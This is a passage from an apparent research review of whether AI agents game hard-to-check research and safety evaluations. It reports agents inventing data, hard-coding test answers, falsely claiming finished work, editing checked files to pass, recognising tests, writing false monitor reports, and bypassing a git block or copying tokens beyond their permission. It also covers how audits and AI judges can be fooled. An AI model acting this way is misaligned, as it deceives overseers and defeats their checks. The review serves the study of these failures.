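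An AI agent can often guess what a small, familiar program does without testing the guess. Removing the testing step from HyVE lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents can more easily misread real language models. The team tried HyVE on ten components that help Meta's Llama-3-8B add three numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had given the best explanations on the small models, but here it got seven of the ten components wrong, often because it treated signals that merely accompany the answer as causes of it. Claude got eight right and two partly right. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a score on artificial circuits can be a poor predictor of performance on a natural one.

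*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between correlation and causation. Ten agents searched 131,072 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that each ideally correspond to a recognisable concept. The agents had to find the feature that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on how well its chosen features separated relevant texts from similar ones, close to the experts' 98.9. The researchers then amplified the features to see whether the model would produce more of the concept. On this test the best agent scored 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts.

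The agents never saw the tests used for scoring, and they often misread their own measurements, so this looks like a lack of skill rather than gaming. But their work would have looked almost as good as the experts' in a report with only the first measurement.

### Reports that do not match the experiments

Goodfire, an interpretability research company, began using agents in its experiments in 2025. Its *You and Your Research Agent* describes three kinds of over-optimism. Some agents took shortcuts, such as inventing data when a bug or a blocked download kept them from the real data. Others described poor results favourably, calling an F1 score of 0.5 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) "meaningful signal" or emphasising the one input in 100 that gave the desired result. Agents also accepted obviously flawed results, such as 100% accuracy caused by a bug, as breakthroughs.

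Goodfire considers the shortcuts deliberate reward hacking or corner-cutting, but attributes the false breakthroughs to a lack of scepticism. It gives no rates for any of these problems. It has had some success with "critic" agents that review the work, and expects better models to fix many of the problems.

*MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) found agents that claimed to have run ablation studies although their code contained none. Other agents reported causal validation but had only run checks without interventions. In an example Chenhao Tan describes, from a task like the Mary and John one, the "validation" code looked up whether a component was on a list of components. Such a check can confirm that the agent had listed a head as a name mover, but it doesn't test what the head does.

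In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested their evaluation system, MechEvalAgent, on 30 projects, 20 by agents and ten by people. The system reads a project's report and code, reruns the experiments and tries the findings on new cases. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had found, plus 51 that they had missed. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when it could not run the code. This fits the earlier finding that reviewers do better with code and logs.

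The capture-recapture calculation used for METR's two detection methods gives an estimate of 153 problems in total here (87 × 118 / 67). The experts and the system together found 138, so both would have missed about 15. This assumes that all the reported problems were real and that the experts and the system made mistakes independently. Some of the disagreements were about matters such as repetitive code, so the estimate is weak evidence about gaming in particular.

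Several of the agents' reports contradicted their own results:

- One agent tried to reproduce the Mary and John circuit. A correct circuit should keep most of the model's preference for the right name when it runs on its own. The agent's circuit kept −4.2%, which means that on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis.
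- Another agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions. Removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.
- A third reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron in a study of multilingual instructions. The number came from a single translation task, not from the average over all tasks. A human expert noticed this and MechEvalAgent did not.

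Bai and colleagues suspect that memory of earlier papers contributed to such conclusions. The agent studying the Mary and John circuit may have reported what those papers led it to expect.

Selective reporting can make an agent's results look worse. In a study of how a model predicts acronyms, an agent calculated its main result from only the first 20 examples and did not mention this. It reported a correlation of 0.66, but the full dataset gave 0.72. People's projects also had gaps. One published repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

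The evaluator also misbehaved in early runs, occasionally editing the files it was checking so that it could justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions almost eliminated these edits.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, asked three AI systems to reproduce the findings of 16 interpretability papers. One experiment required a particular method of steering a model, which means changing its internal activity to alter its behaviour. Claude Code used a different method and fixed the steering strength without systematically trying other values. Human experts saw a larger gap than AI judges did between Claude Code and the team's own, more careful system. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts noticed subtler errors.

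### Explanations fitted to the score

Automatic scores are attractive in interpretability because a sparse autoencoder can produce hundreds of thousands of features, far too many for people to explain by hand. A widely used tool called Delphi shows a language model some texts that activate a feature and asks it to describe the pattern. Delphi then scores the description by having a model use it to predict which other texts will activate the feature.

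Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations of the first 50 features from one autoencoder by hand and judged that 19 of them, or 38%, failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was about what the model would output next. Three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong. The researchers then built an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model, and asked human interpretability experts to explain the same features. The table shows the results for the 27 features that all three explained.

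| Who wrote the explanation | Correct predictions of which sentences activate the feature | Average over three scoring methods |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 83.8% |

One feature responds to "so far" and similar phrases, such as "thus far" and "to date". The human explanation listed all of these and scored 59%. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human experts' explanations were more accurate, but the qualifications in them caused the scoring model to make mistakes. If they are right, the score favors simple explanations over more accurate ones.

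The evidence for this is limited. The human explanations had to meet the researchers' own criteria, and the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was small. A more capable model might have made better use of the details. Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that many features have no neat explanation, which would limit everyone's score.

The agent had a tool for finding features that influence the model's output, but rarely used it because the results did not raise its score. In one run it tested four theories, then reworded its explanation 45 times for a 2% gain without investigating any further. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several styles of explanation and keeping the highest-scoring one. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that every approach they had tried drifted towards gaming the score. Their own work contributed to this, since the agent's explanations became more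 like Delphi's as they revised its instructions.

The clearest case of gaming comes from a neighbouring field. In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), agents designed statistical models, much simpler than neural networks, for tables of data. Each model had to print a description of itself, and a language model had to answer questions about the statistical model's behaviour from that description alone. Some agents wrote the test answers into the descriptions, although their instructions told them not to. They scored well on the 43 tests used during development but much worse on 157 hidden ones, and the researchers found the answers when they read the descriptions. The hidden tests were possible because each question had a definite answer, such as the number a model would predict for a given input.

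### Which failures are gaming

Many of these results clearly fell short of what the task required, but it is often unclear whether the agent took a shortcut or made a mistake.

| Form | Documented case | Trace it leaves | Gaming or incompetence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent story without a causal test | Claude Code in 16 of Khan and colleagues' 31 tasks | No intervention in the code | Could be either |
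| An experiment that the agent never ran | The missing ablation studies | The report and the code disagree | Could be either; Bai, Holtzman and Tan think agents may know the word "ablation" but not the procedure |
| Invented data | Goodfire's agents | Code that generates the data | Gaming, if the report presents the data as real |
| Chosen examples | One good input in 100 | Results for the other 99 in the logs | Probably gaming |
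| An undisclosed small sample | The first 20 acronyms | A line of code that limits the sample | Probably carelessness, since it lowered the result |
| A claim fitted to the score | Test answers in Singh and colleagues' model descriptions | A much lower score on hidden tests | Gaming |
| Rewording for a better score | Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | Many drafts with no new experiments | Gaming in effect, though the set-up encouraged it |
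| A remembered answer | The Mary and John circuit | Often none in the report | Unclear |

Most of these kinds of gaming leave a trace in the code or logs, so they are easier to detect in interpretability research than in purely conceptual work.

Gaming would be harder to catch if the agent ran a real experiment that could not have refuted its claim. For example, an agent could swap the names throughout the Mary and John sentence, observe the predicted shift and truthfully report that activation patching supported its explanation. The code would match the report, and anyone who reran it would get the same result. A reviewer would have to think of the rival explanation that the head copies the first name to see the problem. This is easy enough for a circuit that researchers have studied for years, but harder for a new claim about a large model. The reviewer also could not tell from the logs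 whether the agent had chosen a weak test on purpose.

### Grounding interpretability in objective tasks

A critic of the argument can say that a causal test gives interpretability researchers something like a hard measure. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wants to go further by judging the work on whether it helps with an objective task. He argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers fool themselves very easily without such grounding. His team spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as how well they reconstructed a model's activity, and Nanda feels that it learned little. The team learned more when it tried to use the autoencoders. They were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

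In Nanda's favourite example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but only because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts about being in a test with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference, the model seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, and Anthropic could use them again. The method was crude, but anyone could see whether it changed the model's behaviour.

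An agent could not succeed at a task like this with a fluent explanation alone, but it would be scored, and agents tend to game scores. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply to the team's proposal, broadly endorses it but warns that the harder people optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. Nanda partly anticipates this problem by asking for tasks that both track the long-term goal and give clear results.

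*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* shows how fast an agent can optimise such a measure. It reports that Claude, left overnight to improve sparse autoencoders on an artificial benchmark, raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95. With occasional human input, the score soon reached 0.97, which the author had not thought possible. The gain is real on that benchmark, but a method tuned to artificial data may work less well on a language model.

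Objective tasks also leave some claims untested, including explanations of why an intervention worked. Subtracting a pattern of activity might stop a model from recognising tests, or it might only stop the model from acting on that recognition. The test results could look the same either way, but the difference might matter for a more capable model. Claims that something is absent are also hard to test. If an agent finds and removes one mechanism that produces deception, the model may pass every available test and still have another such mechanism.

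The imagined agent's claim to have found a model's representation of honesty would raise a similar difficulty. A reviewer could amplify the pattern and check whether the model made fewer false statements. If it did, the pattern would be useful, but it might represent caution, or what most people believe, instead of honesty. To tell these apart, the reviewer would need questions on which they lead to different answers, and some independent knowledge of what the model believes. Researchers have that knowledge only in special cases, such as when they have trained a particular belief or flaw into the model.

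## Safety evaluations built or judged by AI

A separate test can show whether a kernel written by an agent works, but there is often no second test for checking a safety evaluation that an agent builds. An agent could seem to succeed by building an evaluation that almost any model would pass, or by judging the results generously. Most of the evidence here concerns weak tests and unreliable judges, and little of it shows that agents took shortcuts, so it is more informative about how often gaming would be detected than about how often it happens.

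### How an automated audit works

Petri, which Chen and colleagues used to test the models their agents had trained, is a typical automated audit. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. An audit has six steps:

1. Someone chooses a behaviour to test for, such as deceiving users.
2. Someone writes a "seed instruction", which describes a situation that might bring the behaviour out. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170.
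3. An auditor model acts out the situation with the model under test. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools, such as the contents of an inbox.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, sycophancy and other behaviours.
5. Software averages the scores over many transcripts, and an AI model may write a summary.
6. People infer how the model will behave in use.

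*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool in which AI does more. A researcher only has to describe a behaviour, and an AI model writes the scenarios. An agent could game any step it carries out.

| Step | What a gamed version could look like | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the behaviour | The agent picks behaviours that the model already avoids | A list of what the agent left out |
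| Writing the scenario | The chance to misbehave is so easy to miss that no model takes it | Running the test on a model known to misbehave |
| Running the model | Something in the set-up gives away the test | A second run without the clue |
| Judging the transcripts | The agent words the rules so that doubtful cases pass | A second judge, or people's verdicts on a sample |
| Combining the scores | A few alarming transcripts disappear into an average | Reading the worst transcripts |
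| Inferring behaviour in use | The report applies a good score to situations that nobody tested | Behaviour in use, if anyone can observe it |

The choice of scenario can affect results more than the choice of model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested how often three coding models went beyond what a user had authorised. The rates ranged from 1% to 94%, depending largely on the scenario. An agent building such an evaluation could therefore greatly lower a model's average rate by leaving out one scenario, and every remaining result would be genuine.

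Honest researchers have also made tests too easy to pass. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the team tried to make scenarios more realistic by placing the chance to misbehave later in the conversation, among routine material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judged by the score alone, they would have seemed better behaved, but when the team read the transcripts, it found that some models had probably missed the opportunity.

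The results also depend on which model plays the auditor. Gupta and colleagues gave some models an artificial quirk, such as growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the model with this quirk scored only about one point higher than the original on a ten-point scale, compared with about six points higher with other auditors. Anyone who saw only GPT-5's results might have concluded that the quirk was almost absent.

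Even accurate scores can lead to wrong conclusions about how a model would behave in real use. Anthropic used Petri to study whether models would, without permission, report wrongdoing by their employers. Some tried to do so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly following a familiar story. If so, their scores may not predict what they would do in a real company.

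### A file called scheming_test.py

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that builds a test for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file scheming_test.py. If the model under test can see the file name, it can tell that it is being tested for scheming. It may then behave well only for that reason, and the agent will report a good result.

This could easily be an innocent mistake. Programmers are taught to give files descriptive names, and the agent may not have considered who else could read this one. But the agent might also have learned in training that people approve of evaluations with clean results. The code, the transcripts and the score would be the same in both cases.

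A reviewer who noticed the file name could change it and run the test again. If the model then behaved worse, the name had probably mattered, although the reviewer still wouldn't know why the agent chose it. Noticing the clue is harder, because a reviewer may not look for a mistake that Bowkis and colleagues think a human researcher would be unlikely to make. They add that models can sometimes recognise an author from subtle features of the writing. The style of an AI-written scenario might therefore give it away, and style is much harder to fix than a file name.

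### AI auditors tested on planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so researchers test auditors on models with planted ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, tested three agents in this way:

- An investigator looked for a hidden goal in one model. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings.
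- An evaluation builder wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had specified. In 88% of runs, its test could tell a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.
- A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many possibly concerning transcripts that a person had to review.

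The 88% is the most relevant figure for evaluations built by AI, and it is fairly encouraging. But the researchers could identify the failed tests only because they knew which model had the flaw.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, using two training methods for each. They then used two other methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses about each model and was counted as successful if any was right.

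With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor, Haiku 4.5, succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Giving the auditor summaries of Petri transcripts lowered the rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. Auditors that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue Petri's suggestions. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a stronger auditor might do better.

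One of the planted flaws was a form of gaming, in which the model hard-coded test answers into its code. A tool that reads a model's internal activity gave the auditors a good clue by pointing to the format of programming-contest problems. They still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to identify the flaw.

*AuditBench* is less informative about false alarms, because every model has a planted flaw and nine wrong guesses don't count against an auditor. False leads still caused trouble with one tool, which altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest. The models often reported problems they didn't have, and the success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%.

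In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to openly sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign models with no planted flaw. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A human researcher who worked with these results for up to two hours identified all five models correctly, but the automated auditor's scores and summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

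The transcripts contained evidence against the other two, and the judge had usually flagged it, but it was lost when the system combined the results. If 2,090 transcripts average 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another ten show blatant sabotage and score 1.0, the overall average is still only 0.204. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Combining different kinds of evidence into an overall safety assessment raises a similar difficulty.

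Five models, three saboteurs and two benign, are too few to estimate error rates. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both benign models in this test a quarter of the time. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say all three saboteurs would have stood out compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

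### Flaws that nobody planted

A planted flaw is something somebody thought of and could describe. The auditors in *AuditBench* also knew there was something to find. In a real audit, nobody knows whether a flaw exists, what kind it might be or when it is reasonable to stop looking.

Planting a flaw may also leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Even within *AuditBench*, the training method made a large difference to how often auditors succeeded. Averaged across tools, they succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, and no one knows which type is more like a future model with a natural flaw. Success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones, as the detector's failure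 on Wen and colleagues' RLHF models suggests.

Natural flaws could also be easier to find than planted ones in some cases, because researchers had trained the *AuditBench* models not to confess and an ordinary model may have had no such training. Anthropic's third agent found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into spiritual themes in some conversations. This shows that auditors can find natural flaws, but it does not show what share they find.

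### How well AI judges agree with people

Two judges will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of harmful patterns in AI responses, an AI judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time. The kappa was 0.71, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. People agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, for a kappa of 0.76. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports similar kappas for judging whether text is unsafe, with 0.71 for models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers, which was at least as good as the agreement between people.

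Gupta and colleagues compared AI judges' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The team had refined the judges' instructions by studying these models' mistakes, so a judge without instructions refined in this way might do worse.

In clear cases, then, a good AI judge agrees with people about as much as people agree with each other. Subtle cases are harder to judge. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models help people break the rules of honest research, three people checked 997 responses. They agreed least, both with each other and with AI judges, when a request's purpose was disguised. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields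 such as finance.

Judges are also less accurate when responses are selected in a way that favors their mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several older judges with 6,642 human verdicts on responses to jailbreak attempts. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, although the sample contained only responses that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful. Some attacks generate many responses and keep the one that a judge rates most harmful. These attacks were often counted as successful only because the judge was wrong. Arcadia's agents exploited an inconsistent judge in much the same way.

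An agent can also influence a judge by writing its rules. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy, and three people confirmed that its meaning had not changed. When small models were the judges, rewording changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than asking again with the same wording. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly always towards "safe". A judge should respond to a real change in the rules, but this gives an agent that writes them a lot of control over the score. With a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than asking again, though 31% of the changes in its verdicts were unjustified reversals on clear cases.

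Some AI judges give false verdicts without being told to. In the test by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the benign models wrote a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026 include frontier models falsifying labels for AI monitoring.

Fixing the rules in advance and having people label a sample would catch many of these problems. But the labels only show how often the judge agrees with people. If people overlook misbehaviour in a transcript, a judge that also overlooks it will be marked correct.

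### When a model recognises the test

A good result is ambiguous if the model recognised that it was being tested. Suppose a safe model always passes, while an unsafe one always passes when it recognises the test and passes 20% of the time when it doesn't. Before testing, the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If unsafe models never recognise the test, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. If they recognise it 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability to only 52%.

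Developers publish test results for new models in system cards, which some users think are too favourable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Nanda's example, had the best overall Petri score for misaligned behaviour in 2025, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic added that the model's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated the comparison, and discussed this in the system card. According to Lim and Neo, the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes audits that start from real internal coding sessions and so should be harder to recognise as tests.

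Training may make a model more likely to suspect that it is being tested. A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* compared an early and a late version of a model from the same training run. Signs that the model suspected a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one example, the model reasoned that the scoring might reward it for declining because a clearance was missing. An agent that games a task also considers what will score well.

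Models do not always say when they suspect they are being tested. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, therefore showed each model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. Models may be worse at recognising a test when nobody asks, so these results probably overstate the problem.

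The team then had the auditor draft several versions of each action, and used a copy of the tested model to criticise them and pick the most realistic. The rates rose to 26%, 7% and 6%. In the more realistic audits, Sonnet 4.6 more often complied with harmful requests hidden in routine work, and Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed. GPT-5.5 behaved better. The new audits were also longer and less blunt, so test recognition may not explain all of these changes. The changes still suggest that the original audits gave a misleading picture of all three models.

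Optimising for realism made the audits drift away from the behaviour they were meant to test. The drift was worst when GPT-5.5 acted as the critic, because only about 9% of its criticisms took account of the test's purpose. An agent rewarded only for realism could produce a convincing conversation that tests nothing. Ahlqvist and colleagues noticed the drift because they measured it separately, and found that realism still improved in the audits that stayed on topic.

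Anthropic notes that Claude models also often mistake genuinely harmful situations for tests. A model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test might therefore behave well in some real emergencies. It might also handle a real situation less carefully because it treats the stakes as unreal.

### Checking evaluations against real use

Developers can check an evaluation by comparing its results with what a model does after release. Lim and Neo describe several problems that developers found by monitoring their own staff's use of new models. Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on the command "git" by giving the command another name. GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job running. Lim and Neo argue that such monitoring picks up behaviour that existing evaluations underrepresent or that models don't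 show when they recognise a test.

Outsiders usually can't see such records, so Lim and Neo built audits from public ones. They cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them. An AI judge found the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions, and in 900 audits no model said outright that it was in a test. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, sometimes bypassed a file's protection even after written instructions forbade it, which fits Moonshot's report that the model is too proactive. When an evaluation's results match experience with a model in use, that is good evidence that the evaluation measures something real.

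Real use also exposes rare failures much better than audits do. If a model fails once in a million conversations, an audit with 2,100 transcripts has about a 0.2% chance of including a failure, while ten million real conversations would include about ten. If each failure is visible and does limited harm, developers can find the problem and fix both the model and the evaluation. Even then it may take a while, as it did when OpenAI took months to discover or disclose incidents involving its agents.

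This kind of checking works well for cars. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* points out that carmakers can crash-test cars and let people drive them in light traffic, and that the usual worst case is a few accidents and a recall. It argues that some AI failures might appear only once a system has far more power than in any test. Experience with weaker models or in less important jobs would not reveal such a failure, and if the damage were irreversible, finding it after release would be too late.

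Other failures might stay hidden because they cause no disaster. For example, a flawed evaluation might lead a company to trust a model as a research assistant when it writes weak arguments that sound convincing. Its users would have to notice the weakness themselves, with no more access to correct answers than the evaluators had.

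## Users' reports on conceptual and other hard-to-check work

Conceptual work seldom has an answer key, so most of the evidence about it comes from people who gave models such work and later learned how well it had gone. The most detailed account is the April 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He had been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for research and large programming projects. He often let them run unsupervised for long periods, with one agent planning the work and assigning parts of it to others.

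### What the agents left out

Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of large, loosely specified tasks undone and then said it had finished. Its final message listed everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and omitted or played down what was missing. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially when a quick look would not reveal whether it had done them. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered right away that it had not.

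The same thing happened with more specific problems:

| Task | What the agent failed to mention | How Greenblatt found out |
|---|---|---|
| Write questions that take several steps to answer | The questions gave away the answer to one of the steps | He asked whether it noticed any issues, and it named the problem immediately |
| Merge several methods for a task with a score | One of the methods was blatantly cheating | It told him when he asked, after he had wasted time on the merged version |
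| Set up new computers with an existing script | The script had reported errors | The computers did not work properly |
| Rewrite a program so that users could interrupt it | The program still ran the old code | Spot checks failed, and when he asked, it said it had not made the change |

In the last case, the agent had described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old code for compatibility. The existing tests all passed, but only because they still tested the old code.

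When a task's constraints were hard or complicated, agents also very often relaxed them, and did not always say so. The easier version was usually of no value. Greenblatt attributes this partly to a lack of understanding. He also suspects that the agents didn't check whether the easier version was reasonable because training hadn't penalized such changes.

He almost never saw an agent express doubt about the quality of its work. If another AI pointed out a gap, the agent might call it future work or blame a lack of time, although there was no time limit. At one point he allowed agents to stop only after writing a set sentence stating that they had completed the whole task, and some wrote it when it was false. He says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, but this comes close.

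The agents often admitted problems when asked, which is encouraging, but a user has to know there is something to ask about. In all four cases in the table, there were also facts a person could check by running a program or reading the data. Greenblatt gives no comparable example of a conceptual argument that turned out to be bad, so his evidence is much more specific about engineering than about conceptual work, where gaming would be hardest to detect.

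### How well AI reviewers coped

Greenblatt used other AI agents to review the work. When he told a reviewer to be critical and to distrust the existing write-ups, it gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple cases. He ran into four problems with harder ones:

- Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews.
- Misleading write-ups partly persuaded reviewers. Occasionally this happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact type of cheating the agent had used.
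- Reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.
- Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if he had not told them to look for it and what kind to look for.

The poor ratings matter most when a reviewer chooses between several attempts at the same task, as Greenblatt's reviewers sometimes did. If a misleading write-up can persuade the reviewer, the gamed attempt has an advantage over the honest ones. Greenblatt has the impression that cheating is more common when he uses such methods, though he cannot rule out that the tasks themselves explain it.

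Greenblatt eventually built checks for the problems he faced, combining detailed instructions with separate reviews. He estimates that they resolved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one, but these figures are impressions, not measurements, and he does not say exactly which problems they refer to. Designing the checks took human judgement, and his overall set-up made the work slower and more bloated. Reviewers also seemed worse at judging a project if the agents had already been using regular reviews to steer it. He attributes this to the agents having in effect optimised their work for one reviewer, which carried over to a somewhat different one.

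### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking". An agent with this tendency tries to appear successful across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other goals. He suspects that motivated reasoning plays a part, in addition to habits left over from training.

He attributes this mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. According to a comment recommending the post to readers of the forum LessWrong, preserved on the Redwood Research discussion page, a grader that cannot tell successful work from work that merely looks successful will reward both equally. Looking successful usually takes less effort, so training will tend to favour it.

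The incentive to bluff can be strong. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise ends with an admission of failure, which earns nothing. A bluff earns the full reward of 1 unless the grader detects it. Honest work earns 0.4 on average and bluffing earns 1 minus the detection rate, so bluffing earns more whenever the detection rate is below 60%. If graders detected only 5% of bluffs, they would have to penalize each detected bluff by more than 11 times the reward for success to make honest work earn more on average.

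Greenblatt separately says that on conceptual and writing tasks, which a program can't help grade, models seem to "barely try" and often appear to be bluffing. He thinks this has partly different causes and is clearly worse for safety work than for capabilities work.

Of the two tendencies, low effort would probably be easier to detect. An agent that seeks apparent success works to be convincing, whereas one that barely tries may hand in an argument that an expert can see is thin. The expert then loses some time but is not misled. A less experienced reader might still accept the argument, especially if it is fluent.

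### How much one user's account can show

Greenblatt is one heavy user, though he also drew on other people's impressions, particularly those of people outside AI companies. He gives agents harder tasks and less supervision than most users do, and he expects the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. His experience comes mainly from two Anthropic models. Some people told him that overselling was less of a problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but that it was also less competent at loosely specified work.

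Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5 but cheated much more, in over half of attempts on some kinds of task. Even his comparison of the two models is uncertain, because he had started giving agents different work at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, and the new tasks may have made cheating more likely.

His account also leaves the detection rate unknown, because he could describe only the failures he eventually noticed. He missed at least some of these at first, since he reports that projects often seemed to be going well until he discovered otherwise.

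Other users describe similar problems. One commenter on the Redwood Research post wrote that Opus 4.6 broke something several times a week and then blamed the failed test on an older fault, almost never checking whether that was true. Another, who runs a company that uses AI to find security flaws, wrote that models that found no flaws would report harmless facts as flaws, such as the lack of a login on a service that was never meant to have one. People who recognise a complaint are more likely to comment on it, so these reports don't show how common the problems are.

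Commenters also pointed to Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude to write a paper in theoretical physics. After several days of corrections, Claude no longer found any mistakes when asked to check its work. Schwartz then discovered that it had left one source of uncertainty out of a plot because the effect looked too large, and had smoothed the curve. He recognised the fault because he knew the standard way to calculate the uncertainty, and he concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

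Many of these failures may come from a lack of skill instead of gaming, as Greenblatt acknowledges. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide some evidence for this. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

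The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents somewhat oversold their work by presenting negative results from undersized experiments as substantial findings, and the graders complained that conclusions did not follow from the evidence. However, Kirgis and colleagues mostly blame the agents' poor judgement. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the budget unspent. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, reproduced nearly all the problems.

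AI reviewers did better here than in Greenblatt's projects. Over dozens of rounds, they never recommended accepting either paper, and they raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats but kept the same approach. So an AI reviewer can sometimes recognise poor open-ended research even when an agent can't fix it.

The human graders were unusually well placed, though, because they had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. A safety team that receives a new argument about future AI systems will rarely have a reader who has already worked out the answer.

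### Forecasts and evidence since April

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would greatly diminish, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work.

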